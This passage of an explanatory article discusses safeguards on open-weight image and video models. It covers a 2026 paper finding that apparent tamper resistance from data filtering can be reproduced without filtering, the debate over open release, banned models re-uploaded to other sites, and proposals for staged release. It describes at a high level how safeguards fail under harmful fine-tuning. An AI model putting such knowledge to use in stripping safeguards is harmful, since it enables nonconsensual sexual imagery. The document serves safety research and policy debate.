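Filtering training data may discourage people without making the model much harder to retrain. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) examined an earlier finding that models trained on filtered data resist harmful fine-tuning. It reproduced much of the apparent resistance in an unfiltered model by changing the weights without changing what the model computes. The paper is about open models in general, so the result may not fully apply to Stable Diffusion.

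### The argument over open release

Open release made much of the research on these safeguards possible. Rando and colleagues' audit of the image filter relied on its public code and concept vectors, and most tests of whether a concept has really been removed need the model's weights. Anyone can also apply a published defence to their own copy. Kamachee and colleagues, who criticise developers for releasing models without enough protection, agree that open models support safety research and help prevent a few companies from holding all the power. They add that a model needs much the same abilities to make consensual adult images as to make abusive ones, so restrictions also affect lawful expression.

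The main objection is that a developer can't enforce a safeguard in a downloaded model or recall a model that turns out to be harmful. Removing files from websites also has a limited effect. After Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, users uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Cui and colleagues found an archive that supplied nearly all the explicit models shared on the 4chan board. Other sites had deleted 63% of the archive's models at least once, but people could still download them.

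Kamachee and colleagues argue that protecting new models is still useful even if old ones will always be available, because small obstacles can deter people with little skill or determination. They point to online piracy, where one study found that removing links from search results increased legal sales by 11% to 14%. The comparison is imperfect, because a film pirate can buy the same film legally, while someone who wants a nonconsensual sexual image of an acquaintance has no legal alternative. Their argument is stronger for new abilities, such as realistic video, because older models are a poorer substitute.

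Kamachee and colleagues suggest releasing a model in stages, for example by first letting people fine-tune it on the developer's servers. Outside researchers could then find out which safeguards survive retraining while the developer still controls the model and can fix them. The team reviewed the technical reports for ten popular open video models, including Stability AI's Stable Video Diffusion, and found none that mentioned testing a model's safety after fine-tuning.
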